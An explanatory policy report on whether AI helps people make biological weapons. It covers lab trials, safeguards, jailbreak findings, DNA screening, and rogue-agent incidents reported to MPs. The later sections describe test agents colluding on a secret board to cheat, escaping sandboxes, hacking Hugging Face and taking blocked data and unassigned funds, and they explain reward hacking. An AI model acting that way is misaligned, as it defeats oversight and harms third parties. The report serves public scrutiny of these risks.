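The best evidence on practical work is from Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people, most of them undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use AI and the internet, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. The people judging the results didn't know who was in which group.

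The participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic code, but used only a harmless virus. They got safety training and a short course on using AI, but no instructions for the experiments and no help from staff. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

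The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

There were only nine successes in total, so the result is consistent with AI having either cut the success rate to a quarter or multiplied it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. The tasks were much harder than expected, so the trial had little more than a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect", which seems about right.

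The AI group did make more progress along the way, with a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6, which includes both no effect and a doubling.

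More than half of the beginners in the internet group, who had no mentor and no AI, managed to grow cells. Experts had expected this to be hard to learn without a mentor, because it depends on clean technique and on seeing whether cells look healthy. The result supports the argument of Jia and colleagues that people can pick up basic laboratory skills fairly easily. The results on the other two core tasks support the opposite view, since most people failed them with or without AI.

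The trial was easier than a real plot in some ways. Participants had an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, some of the work was simpler, and nobody had to combine the steps into one project. But participants couldn't study at home, ask anyone for advice or continue after eight weeks, all of which a patient terrorist could do.

Two other sources add a little laboratory evidence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study by Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, compared inexperienced people with and without AI, but it had no more than ten participants. The AI Security Institute reports that beginners in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no numbers for this. The Active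 Site trial found no such link, which could also arise because people whose experiments are going well have more to ask about.

All of these laboratory studies involved beginners. No published trial seems to have compared trained scientists' laboratory work with and without AI. This is a serious gap because Lentzos and Inglesby both consider skilled people the more immediate concern.

### Why exam scores don't carry over to the bench

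People who understand the experiment write the exam questions, so the questions use the right terms and include the details that matter. A beginner may not notice a problem, or may ask about the wrong detail. A model may then give a useless answer, even if it could solve the same problem when an expert described it.

Beginners are also bad at spotting mistakes, so they may spend a week on a strange suggestion from a model that an expert could ignore. Long procedures make this worse. If a model's advice had a 90% chance of being right at each of 20 steps, it would have only about a 12% chance of being right at all of them. People can go back and correct errors, but only if they can work out which step failed.

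Tacit knowledge is another obstacle. Both groups in the Active Site trial said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model, probably because videos show how to carry out the physical steps. Models can comment on photographs, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded one. By the end of the trial, the AI group found AI less helpful than they had in the second week, while the internet group had become more convinced that AI would have helped.

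These explanations all concern how the person and the model interacted. A simpler explanation is that the models were often wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports the results of SecureBio and RAND's examination of participants' conversations and notebooks for the DNA task. The original study had counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right components. Only 12 of them completed the task, so most seemed to have failed because they lacked practical skill.

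The notebooks, however, showed that many people had asked for both right and wrong components and then used the wrong ones. Of the 60 people who got as far as asking for materials, 31 made their last attempt with components or a method that could not have worked. The other 29 had a workable plan and 12 of them succeeded, so the success rate for the practical work might have been as high as 41%, instead of 21%.

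The 41% success rate probably overstates how well beginners in general would do with the right plan, because the people who found it may also have been more careful or talented. Practical skill still mattered, since 17 people had the right plan and failed. But choosing the plan is desk work, which models should be good at, and better advice from them would have given more people a chance of succeeding.

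According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. This weakens the most reassuring interpretation of the trial, but it is not a substitute for a new trial, because people may still ignore better advice or get stuck at the next step.

### The finding about plasmids

Some coverage of McCallum's speech paired his warning with a more reassuring result from AISI. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reported that models had beaten experts on biology questions but still struggled to design a complete plasmid, a small ring of DNA that biologists routinely use in genetic engineering.

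AISI did find this, but in 2025, not 2026. The result is in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) dates the report to 18 December 2025. Those models were at least a year old when McCallum spoke.

To design a plasmid, a model has to find the right genetic sequences, put them together in the right order and produce a correct file. The models could find the sequences in online databases even when the instructions didn't name them. They tended to fail later, for example by joining the pieces in the wrong order. The AI Security Institute still thought that AI might cut the time for this kind of work from weeks to days, mainly because AI agents can gather and combine information from several sources and use specialist software.

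Other tests suggest that AI may be able to get around the practical difficulties in the Active Site trial by using laboratory robots. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, an AI agent wrote the instructions for a robot, which successfully assembled DNA in all three runs. SecureBio warns that its tests cover only "a narrow slice" of what an attacker would need, and that many other barriers remain.

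The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (26 October 2026) describes an evaluation of whether AI agents can recreate biological design tools whose developers have published only partial details. Some developers withhold details to prevent misuse, but this will give less protection if agents can fill in what is missing.

### How old are the models in these studies?

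A laboratory trial takes months to run and months more to analyse. Active Site finished its experiments in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Companies released several generations of models in the meantime.

| Work | Newest models tested | Age when McCallum spoke | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | April 2025 | 18 months | Best model beat 94% of virologists |
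| Zhang and colleagues | Mid-2025 | About 16 months | Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on paper |
| Hong and colleagues | August 2025, though most sessions came before these | 14 months | No significant difference in completing the core laboratory tasks |
| AI Security Institute | October 2025 | 12 months | Better than experts on questions, weak on complete plasmids |

The delay is worst for the result that people find most reassuring. Models have improved on exams since 2025, but nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as future work and expected that the trials could find more uplift.

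The Active Site result is good evidence that AI did not turn many beginners into competent virologists in summer 2025, but weak evidence about what a beginner could do with AI now.

### What the companies conclude about their own models

The main evidence on the newest models comes from system cards, the documents in which companies report safety tests when they release a model. Anthropic uses two levels of biological and chemical risk in its cards. A model reaches the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. The second concerns new kinds of weapon, and whether a model can do the work of experts or greatly speed it up.

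In June 2026 Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5 at the first level but not the second. It called this decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its test results. Anthropic gave teams of experts two research problems, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth metals. Most participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no team has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was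 good at searching the literature and running analyses, but poor at judging which ideas were new or which details mattered.

This fits the view that AI speeds up skilled people's work but does not yet replace their judgement. A skilled team can supply that judgement itself, so the low feasibility score is less reassuring than it seems.

Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of the second level but criticized Anthropic for not saying what result would have reached it. The criticism is fair, because a company that sets the threshold after seeing the results can always conclude that a slightly better model still falls short, and it has a commercial reason to do so.

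OpenAI and Google use similar levels. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a beginner cause severe harm. It classified GPT-5 the same way a month later. In August 2025 Google said that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning threshold for help with such weapons. That November it judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the level of concern itself. Both companies have released much stronger models since.

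Anthropic treats its models as able to help people with basic technical training, while the Active Site trial found little benefit for beginners. These conclusions differ partly because they concern different groups, and partly because the companies' classifications are cautious. Companies apply a level when they can't rule out that a model has reached it, whereas a trial is designed to find positive evidence of an effect. Caution is the more sensible rule when the possible harm is very large and trials are slow.

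A model that reaches a level gets stricter safeguards, which can differ between products built on the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two products share one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply to use Mythos, which has looser ones. McCallum said that unskilled people might become more capable if governments failed to put guardrails around AI. This is close to Anthropic's position, because the company's judgement about the first level describes what the model could do without guardrails.

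## What stands between an AI user and a biological weapon?

Someone who wanted AI's help to make a biological weapon would first face the model's safeguards, and later the checks that companies make before they sell synthetic DNA. If an attack still happened, disease surveillance and vaccines could limit the harm. In Britain, the safeguards and DNA checks are mostly voluntary, and no company can enforce safeguards on a model that anyone can download.

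None of these defences works against every attacker. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis with nine layers of defence. The analysts argue that cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker but mostly can't block a state programme, which other countries have to deter instead. So the model safeguards and DNA checks address McCallum's worry about unskilled people better than Lentzos's and Inglesby's worry about governments.

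### Safeguards on the model

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but some models refuse far more often than others. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that the share of questions about dangerous biology that a model refused ranged from less than 10% to almost all. Many of the models that seldom refused were older or smaller, so they may also have been less able to give dangerous help.

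Some companies add filters that work separately from the model's own training. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes its filters as smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that look for dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic writes rules that separate allowed from restricted biology, then trains the classifier on examples based on those rules. When the classifier detects restricted material, the system sends the request to a less capable model. In its November 2026 release, Anthropic kept this approach for Fable 5.2 and loosened it for the approved organisations that use Mythos 5.2.

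Companies can also look for suspicious patterns across an account. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. It is also introducing a system that leaves the data in a business customer's own storage. Automated checks still run on the data, but the customer normally does any human review, as Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains. This protects confidential research but makes it more important to vet customers carefully.

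These safeguards are mostly promises that the company making them can change. The EU is a partial exception. Its AI Act, which has no equivalent in British law, requires makers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce severe risks. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's summary of an international scientific review, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the European Commission's enforcement powers.

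The best independent evidence on whether safeguards work comes from AISI. It found "universal jailbreaks", which bypass safeguards for many different requests, in every system it tested, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. But the safeguards varied widely in strength, usually with how much effort the company had put in. For biological misuse, AISI's testers needed about 40 times as long to defeat one model's safeguards as those of a model released six months earlier. Strong safeguards therefore seem to stop casual users with little skill and slow down experts, though these tests date from 2025.

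Evidence on the newest filters comes mainly from the companies. When Anthropic relaxed its biology filter in August 2026, it published a figure for the fall in blocked requests. It said only that the new filter would still "generally trigger" on harmful and research-level content. To assess the filter, an outsider would need to know how often it misses such content.

### What the safeguards cost researchers

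Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it could not yet reliably tell which ones were harmless. It said that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reported users' complaints that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped halfway through a task.

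The August update cut biology-related blocks by about 85%, which helped patients, students and doctors most. Fable still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development. The same month, the company was offering scientists up to $50,000 in credits per project, but Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said those in biology and chemistry would have to use its Opus models.

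The lost research could be valuable. Many medicines work by attaching to a particular molecule in the body. In September, Anthropic reported that nearly 50% of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed to do this attached to their targets in laboratory tests, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%.

But a researcher with Opus may not lose much of this. On a protein-design test, Anthropic scored Mythos 5.2 at 85.1% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, at 82.6%. The small gap also matters for safety, because sending a request to a weaker model protects people only if that model is much less useful to an attacker or has good safeguards of its own. Protein design is ordinary medical research and not a measure of danger, so the gap may be wider for the abilities that matter most.

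Vetted access is meant to give researchers the full model without giving it to everyone. In September, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to some organisations in the United States, through a programme it had developed with the US government. By November it had expanded the programme. Earlier in the year, US export controls had interrupted access to Mythos 5. A British laboratory that relies on such a model therefore depends on decisions by the US government as well as by Anthropic.

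Vetting may also favour large, established institutions, which find it easier to prove who they are, and it can't exclude every dangerous insider. The army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax attacks worked at the kind of laboratory that would pass vetting.

### Models that anyone can download

These protections all depend on the company running the model itself. If a company releases a model's weights, it can no longer repair the safeguards, choose the users or withdraw the model. The AI Security Institute calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible", because people can remove the safeguards and run copies on private computers that nobody monitors.

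Many open-weight models have weak safeguards even before anyone tampers with them. SecureBio found that the best of those it tested refused fewer than half of its dangerous questions. SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, tested GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model refused none of the biology tasks that could serve good or harmful ends, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

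SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading American models on biology and hacking. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January, across a broad set of tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records an October estimate of six to seven months for hacking. The gap in biology could differ from both, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to be several years.

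People can probably now download models about as capable as some that companies thought too risky to release without strong safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and classed it as "High" on biological capability. It scores 150 on Epoch's index of general ability, and Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone could download from April 2026, scores 151.6. The difference is well within the margin of error, and the index does not measure biological danger.

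Safeguards on the leading models therefore give defenders more time, probably less than a year. In cyber security, defenders can use that time to repair flaws. A few months help less in biology, because a government can't pass a law on DNA sales or build a vaccine factory as quickly as a software company can issue an update.

Developers still have good reasons to release open-weight models. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can adapt them and collaborate more easily. They also give biologists an alternative when a commercial model blocks their work. Developers can try to leave hazardous material out of a model's training data, but AISI has seen less progress in protecting open-weight models than closed ones, according to Transformer.

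Biological design tools are even less protected. BISI reports that only 3% of the 375 tools in one survey had any safeguards. Among the highest-performing tools, 23% had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source, so about one in seven of the best tools were both risky and freely available. Many come from university scientists, who publish their software so that others can check and build on it. These scientists have no security staff to vet users.

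### Checks on orders for DNA

Biologists often order custom DNA from specialist companies. The company can check whether the order matches a known pathogen or toxin, and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. These checks apply whichever AI model the customer used, including one with no safeguards. They also restrict access to materials, which AI does little to make easier to obtain.

Britain's screening guidance dates from October 2024 and was still voluntary in February 2026. Lord Vallance, a minister, confirmed this in a written answer on 11 February and said officials were monitoring how widely companies had adopted the guidance (Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026) reproduces the exchange). He gave no uptake figures and mentioned no plan to legislate. The government has at least been looking at its options, since the science department (DSIT) and the research institute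 RAND Europe have surveyed users of synthetic DNA about screening policy.

British law is stricter about the dangerous organisms themselves. Under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, laboratories must tell the Home Office if they hold certain pathogens or toxins, and the police can require them to improve security. People who handle related synthetic DNA must also comply with the Act, but companies can still choose whether to check a DNA order before sending it.

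The UK government explained its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* by saying that wider access to synthetic DNA "may present a small increase in biosecurity risk". The guidance lists AI among the developments that may increase the danger. McCallum sounded far more worried two years later, though the two views are compatible if he was ranking dangers by severity rather than likelihood. If ministers share his concern, the case for leaving the checks voluntary looks weak, unless compulsory checks would cost far more than they are worth.

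The United States tried to use its research budget instead. Under a 2024 framework, federal agencies were to make the scientists they fund buy DNA only from companies that screen. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, promises an update once the new framework is available. California's public universities may face additional requirements, according to the Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*.

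In a letter on 3 June 2026, scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials were still asking for compulsory screening and record-keeping. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) described the letter as a rare point of agreement. A bipartisan bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026, would make screening compulsory for DNA companies.

Screening of synthetic nucleic acids is uneven across the European Union. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares voluntary guidance, conditions on EU research funding and public purchasing, and an EU-wide legal duty. The European Commission proposed compulsory checks in December 2025 as part of a draft Biotech Act, but they will not be binding unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt them.

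Nobody has shown how many attacks screening has prevented, and it would be hard to do so because a company that turns away a suspicious order rarely learns what the customer wanted it for. The argument for making screening compulsory rests more on incentives. Screening by nine companies in ten would stop fewer than nine attackers in ten, because a customer refused by one company can go to another. Companies that screen also pay for checks that their competitors avoid.

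A legal duty to screen orders would not be enough by itself, because most screening systems compare orders with lists of known dangers and are less reliable when AI helps to design something new. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* argues for better screening technology as well as compulsory screening, which seems right, since better software would do little about companies that don't use it.

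### Limiting the harm

Disease surveillance, vaccines and treatments can help against an outbreak whether it began naturally, in a laboratory accident or with an attack. They matter most against a government's weapons programme, which may not need a commercial chatbot or DNA supplier.

The UK Biological Security Strategy, published in June 2023, combines this work with prevention. It aims to make Britain resilient to biological threats by 2030. The plan is to understand the threats, prevent them where possible, detect them early and respond quickly. The Cabinet Office coordinates the strategy, and the UK Health Security Agency monitors human disease. The strategy is policy, not law, so ministers can change it or fail to fund it. But it relies partly on law. Doctors in England must report suspected cases of certain infections, and the Biological Weapons Act 1974 makes it a crime to develop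 or possess a biological weapon.

Early detection matters because infections can multiply quickly. If cases double every five days, finding an outbreak ten days sooner means that only a quarter as many people have caught the disease by the time the response begins. In 2022 the Health Security Agency found poliovirus in London's sewage before doctors had seen anyone paralysed by it. The health service offered young children in the city an extra vaccine dose, and no cases of paralysis followed. This shows that the system can give useful warning of a disease it already tests for, but a new organism would be harder to detect.

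Vaccines take longer. British regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The strategy supports an international aim of having vaccines, tests and treatments ready within 100 days, which nobody had achieved for a new disease when the government adopted it. Even 100 days would be too slow for the first people infected. A vaccine developed after an attack would also do little against a toxin, which can harm people within hours or days and does not spread between them.

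The strategy also supports microbial forensics, the science of tracing where an organism came from. A government that expects investigators to identify it has more reason not to attack, so this work could help with the deterrence that the analysts in ScholarPeer recommend. But tracing can be slow, and the FBI took almost seven years to name its suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks.

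## Can AI itself become the threat, and what did OpenAI tell MPs?

AI systems have already broken into other organisations' computers without anyone telling them to. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 13 October, the day of McCallum's speech, OpenAI told MPs that more such incidents might come to light. In the cases companies have described, the agents were mostly trying to finish a task or score well in a test, and none shows an AI system setting out to harm people. Experts disagree about whether these incidents are engineering faults or early signs that people could lose control of AI.

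### Alignment and loss of control

McCallum's warnings about cyber attacks, terrorism and biological weapons concern people misusing AI. When he said that humanity had no experience of an actor smarter than itself, he meant that AI itself could be the opponent. Researchers study this danger under the names "alignment" and "loss of control".

An AI system is aligned if it does what the people responsible for it intend. Some definitions are stricter. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing published the day before the speech, describes the aim as systems that benefit people and are "aligned with human values". The two aims can conflict, because a model that helped a terrorist would be doing what its user intended but not what most other people wanted.

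*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes misalignment as failing to follow instructions, or taking actions that the developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. This definition is broad enough to include failures that do not threaten national security, such as a model deleting a file it should have kept.

Loss of control is more serious. It means that AI systems act outside human oversight and people can't readily stop them. Some politicians use the phrase more loosely. In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let officials intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario". A Reuters story reposted by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors, explained this as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. Under the bill, a developer could lose control for a minute and then regain it, whereas the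 stricter definition depends on whether anyone can regain it.

The methods MI5 uses against human opponents don't work on a computer program. These include recruiting informants, following suspects and helping the police to arrest them. Fear of prison, which makes some people give up a plot, doesn't deter a program either.

But MI5 does have to work out who is behind an attack. A government department that finds an intruder in its network may not know at first whether the intruder is a Russian officer, a criminal or an AI agent that has escaped from a test in California. Blaming a foreign government for an American company's accident could cause a diplomatic crisis. MI5 also knows a lot about insiders, people who misuse the access their employer gave them. An organisation that gives an AI agent passwords and permission to act has a similar problem. Some of the same precautions help, such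 as limiting what the agent can reach and having someone else check its work.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a group of models in spring 2026. The company said the models began colluding on how to cheat instead of answering the test questions, and they swapped ideas on a secret message board throughout May and June. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that staff did not notice for weeks. The models eventually reached the internet. Staff spotted this and cleaned up the affected system, but the models got out again two days later and nobody noticed. OpenAI shut them down only after they broke into Hugging Face's network in July.

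Hundreds of agents took part, according to Brangham and Norris of the American broadcaster PBS. A company can run many copies of one model at once, so this doesn't mean that hundreds of different AI systems had the same fault.

The incident meets the American bill's definition of loss of control. It only partly meets the stricter definition, because OpenAI could stop the agents once it knew what they were doing. The company's main failure was in detecting the problem. That isn't very comforting, because being able to switch a system off doesn't help if nobody knows it needs to be done, and the first clean-up had not worked.

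OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and promised to publish a technical report after a review, according to Fortune (2026). ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that the chief executive described the incident as the first cyber attack by an autonomous agent and called for OpenAI to release the details so that others could study them. Some observers praised OpenAI for being frank, but David Krueger, who founded a group that campaigns against the race to build more powerful AI, told Common Dreams, "I will celebrate when they stop putting my life at risk."

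American politicians of both parties asked OpenAI for explanations. Ogles and Ramirez (2026), the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on a House cyber security subcommittee, asked how companies could make their testing environments more secure. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, asked for the logs of what the agents had done. OpenAI's reply on 31 August did not include them, and Casar called the response "insufficient" in a second letter (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

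Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Britain's AI minister on 4 September. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026), she asked what companies had to report after such an incident and whether the government still thought their voluntary promises were enough.

### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta

The law firm Trowers & Hamlins wrote that most of the other similar incidents known by then happened in tests that Irregular, a cyber security company, ran for Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The models were supposed to be offline, but Irregular accidentally left them with internet access. Anthropic called its incidents, which involved three models, an "operational failure".

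Trowers & Hamlins attributed the open connection to human error or "miscommunication" between Irregular and the AI companies. The firm added that the models were doing the kind of work they had been built to do. That helps explain the incidents but isn't very reassuring, because customers will deliberately give agents with the same abilities access to the internet.

### The hearing on 13 October

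McCallum gave his speech on the same day as the first hearing of a new parliamentary inquiry into AI safety. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) Committee had invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to appear three weeks earlier. The questions it published in advance, in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), included whether the law should require safety tests before a company releases a model, and whether companies would accept a duty to report serious incidents, such as deception by a model or evidence that human control might be failing.

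The MPs began with critics of the industry, including former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists them as Daniel Kokotajlo, Aengus Lynch, Steven Adler and Geoffrey Irving.

Kokotajlo, who now runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, told MPs, "I would say that the risk tolerance across the industry is catastrophically high." He had resigned from OpenAI because he came to believe that it would not behave responsibly as it tried to build superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at almost everything. He also said that he had felt pressure to "mince my words" in public, and that some internal research and forecasts had been blocked from publication. Koopman (2026) reported his evidence in the City AM article *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher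 warns MPs*.

Steven Adler, who also used to work at OpenAI, told the MPs that people there had resisted calling the technology "dangerous". He said that whether it is dangerous "does not depend on whether you call it dangerous".

These men's accounts are good evidence of what OpenAI was like when they worked there, but weaker evidence of its current safeguards. Adler, who left in late 2024, acknowledged that its culture may have changed since. Kokotajlo's view of the whole industry is an expert opinion about how much risk is acceptable, and other experts disagree with him.

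City AM adds in its summary that a former OpenAI researcher told the committee about an Anthropic employee who "considered a five per cent chance of AI plotting against humanity". This could mean that the employee believed the chance was 5% or only discussed what such a chance would imply. Either way, this was a second-hand account of one person's thinking, so MPs should not treat 5% as a measurement.

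The companies' session followed an hour later. The scheduled witnesses were Lord Booth-Smith for Anthropic, Tom Duff Gordon for OpenAI, Owen Larter for Google DeepMind and Rob Sherman for Meta. Booth-Smith and Duff Gordon run their companies' policy work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and Sherman runs Meta's worldwide. Policy staff can explain their company's views on new laws, but engineers could better explain how an agent escaped from a test.

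The MPs put the former employees' evidence to the companies and asked how they worked with AISI. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, said afterwards that he had heard "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe". In his statement, published in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), he did not attribute a position to any company. "Disarray" could describe a deep split over whether testing should be compulsory or a narrower argument about how to do it. Byrne was also making the case for new rules, and disagreement among the companies helps that case because it suggests they won't agree on a common standard by themselves.

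The last witnesses were Henry de Zoete, the director of AISI, and two senior civil servants. Byrne said officials admitted the government had still not decided how or when to act. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's November report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), listed the lack of compulsory incident reporting as one of ten gaps in Britain's rules.

### "I cannot assure the committee"

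OpenAI's answer about rogue AI was the most quoted of the afternoon. According to Constantin, the company told MPs, "I cannot assure the committee," and warned that more incidents might come to light.

The answer sounds worse than it is, because a company can count only the incidents it has found. The number it has missed depends on how good its checks are. By the end of that week OpenAI had published 19 incidents. If its checks catch 95% of incidents, about one more remains undiscovered. If they catch only half, there are about 19 more. Nobody knows the true rate, so a witness who promised that there were no others would have been guessing.

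OpenAI's record also gave it reason to be careful. Most of the 19 incidents date from May or June, and Forlini reported that months passed before the company found them or made them public. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company published six of them on 16 September, when it also began a new internal process for reporting safety problems.

A week before the hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would disclose more incidents, but none as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). Altman could speak only about incidents OpenAI had already found, so his reassurance doesn't contradict what the company told MPs.

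Four more incidents became public in the week of the hearing. All had happened in June, and OpenAI had found three of them in August or September. When its witness appeared before the committee, OpenAI therefore already knew about at least three of the incidents that "might" come to light.

OpenAI classed two of the four as "critical". In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. OpenAI did not name the website or the country. In the other, a model looking up public data got into an organisation's internal systems and changed them. Forlini reported a third case, in which a model being tested found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used the funds to make a payment. These cases are less dramatic than hacking Hugging Face, so Altman's description was probably fair, but they would all be illegal if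 a person did them on purpose.

### What OpenAI says it has changed

OpenAI had described its safeguards to American lawmakers in its letter of 31 August. Automated alerts now page researchers and security engineers when an agent seems to be misbehaving. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they pause the agent's work. The company eventually aims to have a system that shuts down severe cases without waiting for a person, according to The Next Web (2026).

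A fast AI agent can do a lot in half an hour, even though that is a quick response for a person on call. In a real emergency, the agent might keep running for most of that time while staff investigated the alert. Automatic shutdown would remove this delay, but false alarms would then interrupt harmless work, and a company frustrated by the interruptions might be tempted to make the alerts less sensitive.

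The letter also promised closer monitoring of the tools agents use and the steps they take, and said OpenAI had made it harder for models to reach the internet during safety tests, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says*. By mid-October, OpenAI said it had blocked models from accessing the live internet during training and evaluation, and had extended its monitoring for misalignment to all training and evaluation.

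Blocking a model's internet access is the most reliable of these measures, because it works even if the monitoring fails. But it protects the public only during testing. Customers want agents that can use real websites, and a company that has never watched a model use them will know less about how it behaves there. Realistic copies of websites would help, as long as the model behaves the same way on a copy as on the real site.

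### Engineering fault or loss of control?

There is good evidence that poor engineering let the agents out. Casar wrote that OpenAI's reply revealed "significant security errors" by the company and in the outside software it used, including improper sandboxing. A sandbox is a sealed-off environment where a program can run without affecting anything else. In Irregular's tests, someone had left a connection open. On this view, companies should fix these mistakes like any other security problem, and the word "rogue" makes the incidents sound more mysterious than they are.

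When the models hacked, they were also doing a job that people had given them, as OpenAI had told them to do well in a hacking test. Oliver Buckley, a professor of cyber security at Loughborough University, said that the model "didn't 'go rogue' in the sci-fi sense". But in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident*, he said the incident "feels different" from earlier uses of AI in hacking, because the model treated the internet as one more obstacle between it and its goal.

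A badly built sandbox explains how the agents were able to get out but not why they did. An employee who finds a neighbouring office unlocked doesn't usually go in and copy the files. Rep. Greg Casar's first letter, also published by his office, describes an incident in which a model that should have had no internet access got online both because of a mistake in the set-up and because it could exploit a security flaw.

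Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has suggested why models behave like this. Developers train a model by having it attempt many tasks while a scoring program, often another AI model, marks the results. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Suppose honest attempts at a hard task pass 30% of the time, and cheating passes 90% because the scoring program doesn't detect it. The model will learn to cheat, though nobody wanted it to. Bengio said there was "reason to believe successful cheating was actually rewarded" in the training of OpenAI's agents.

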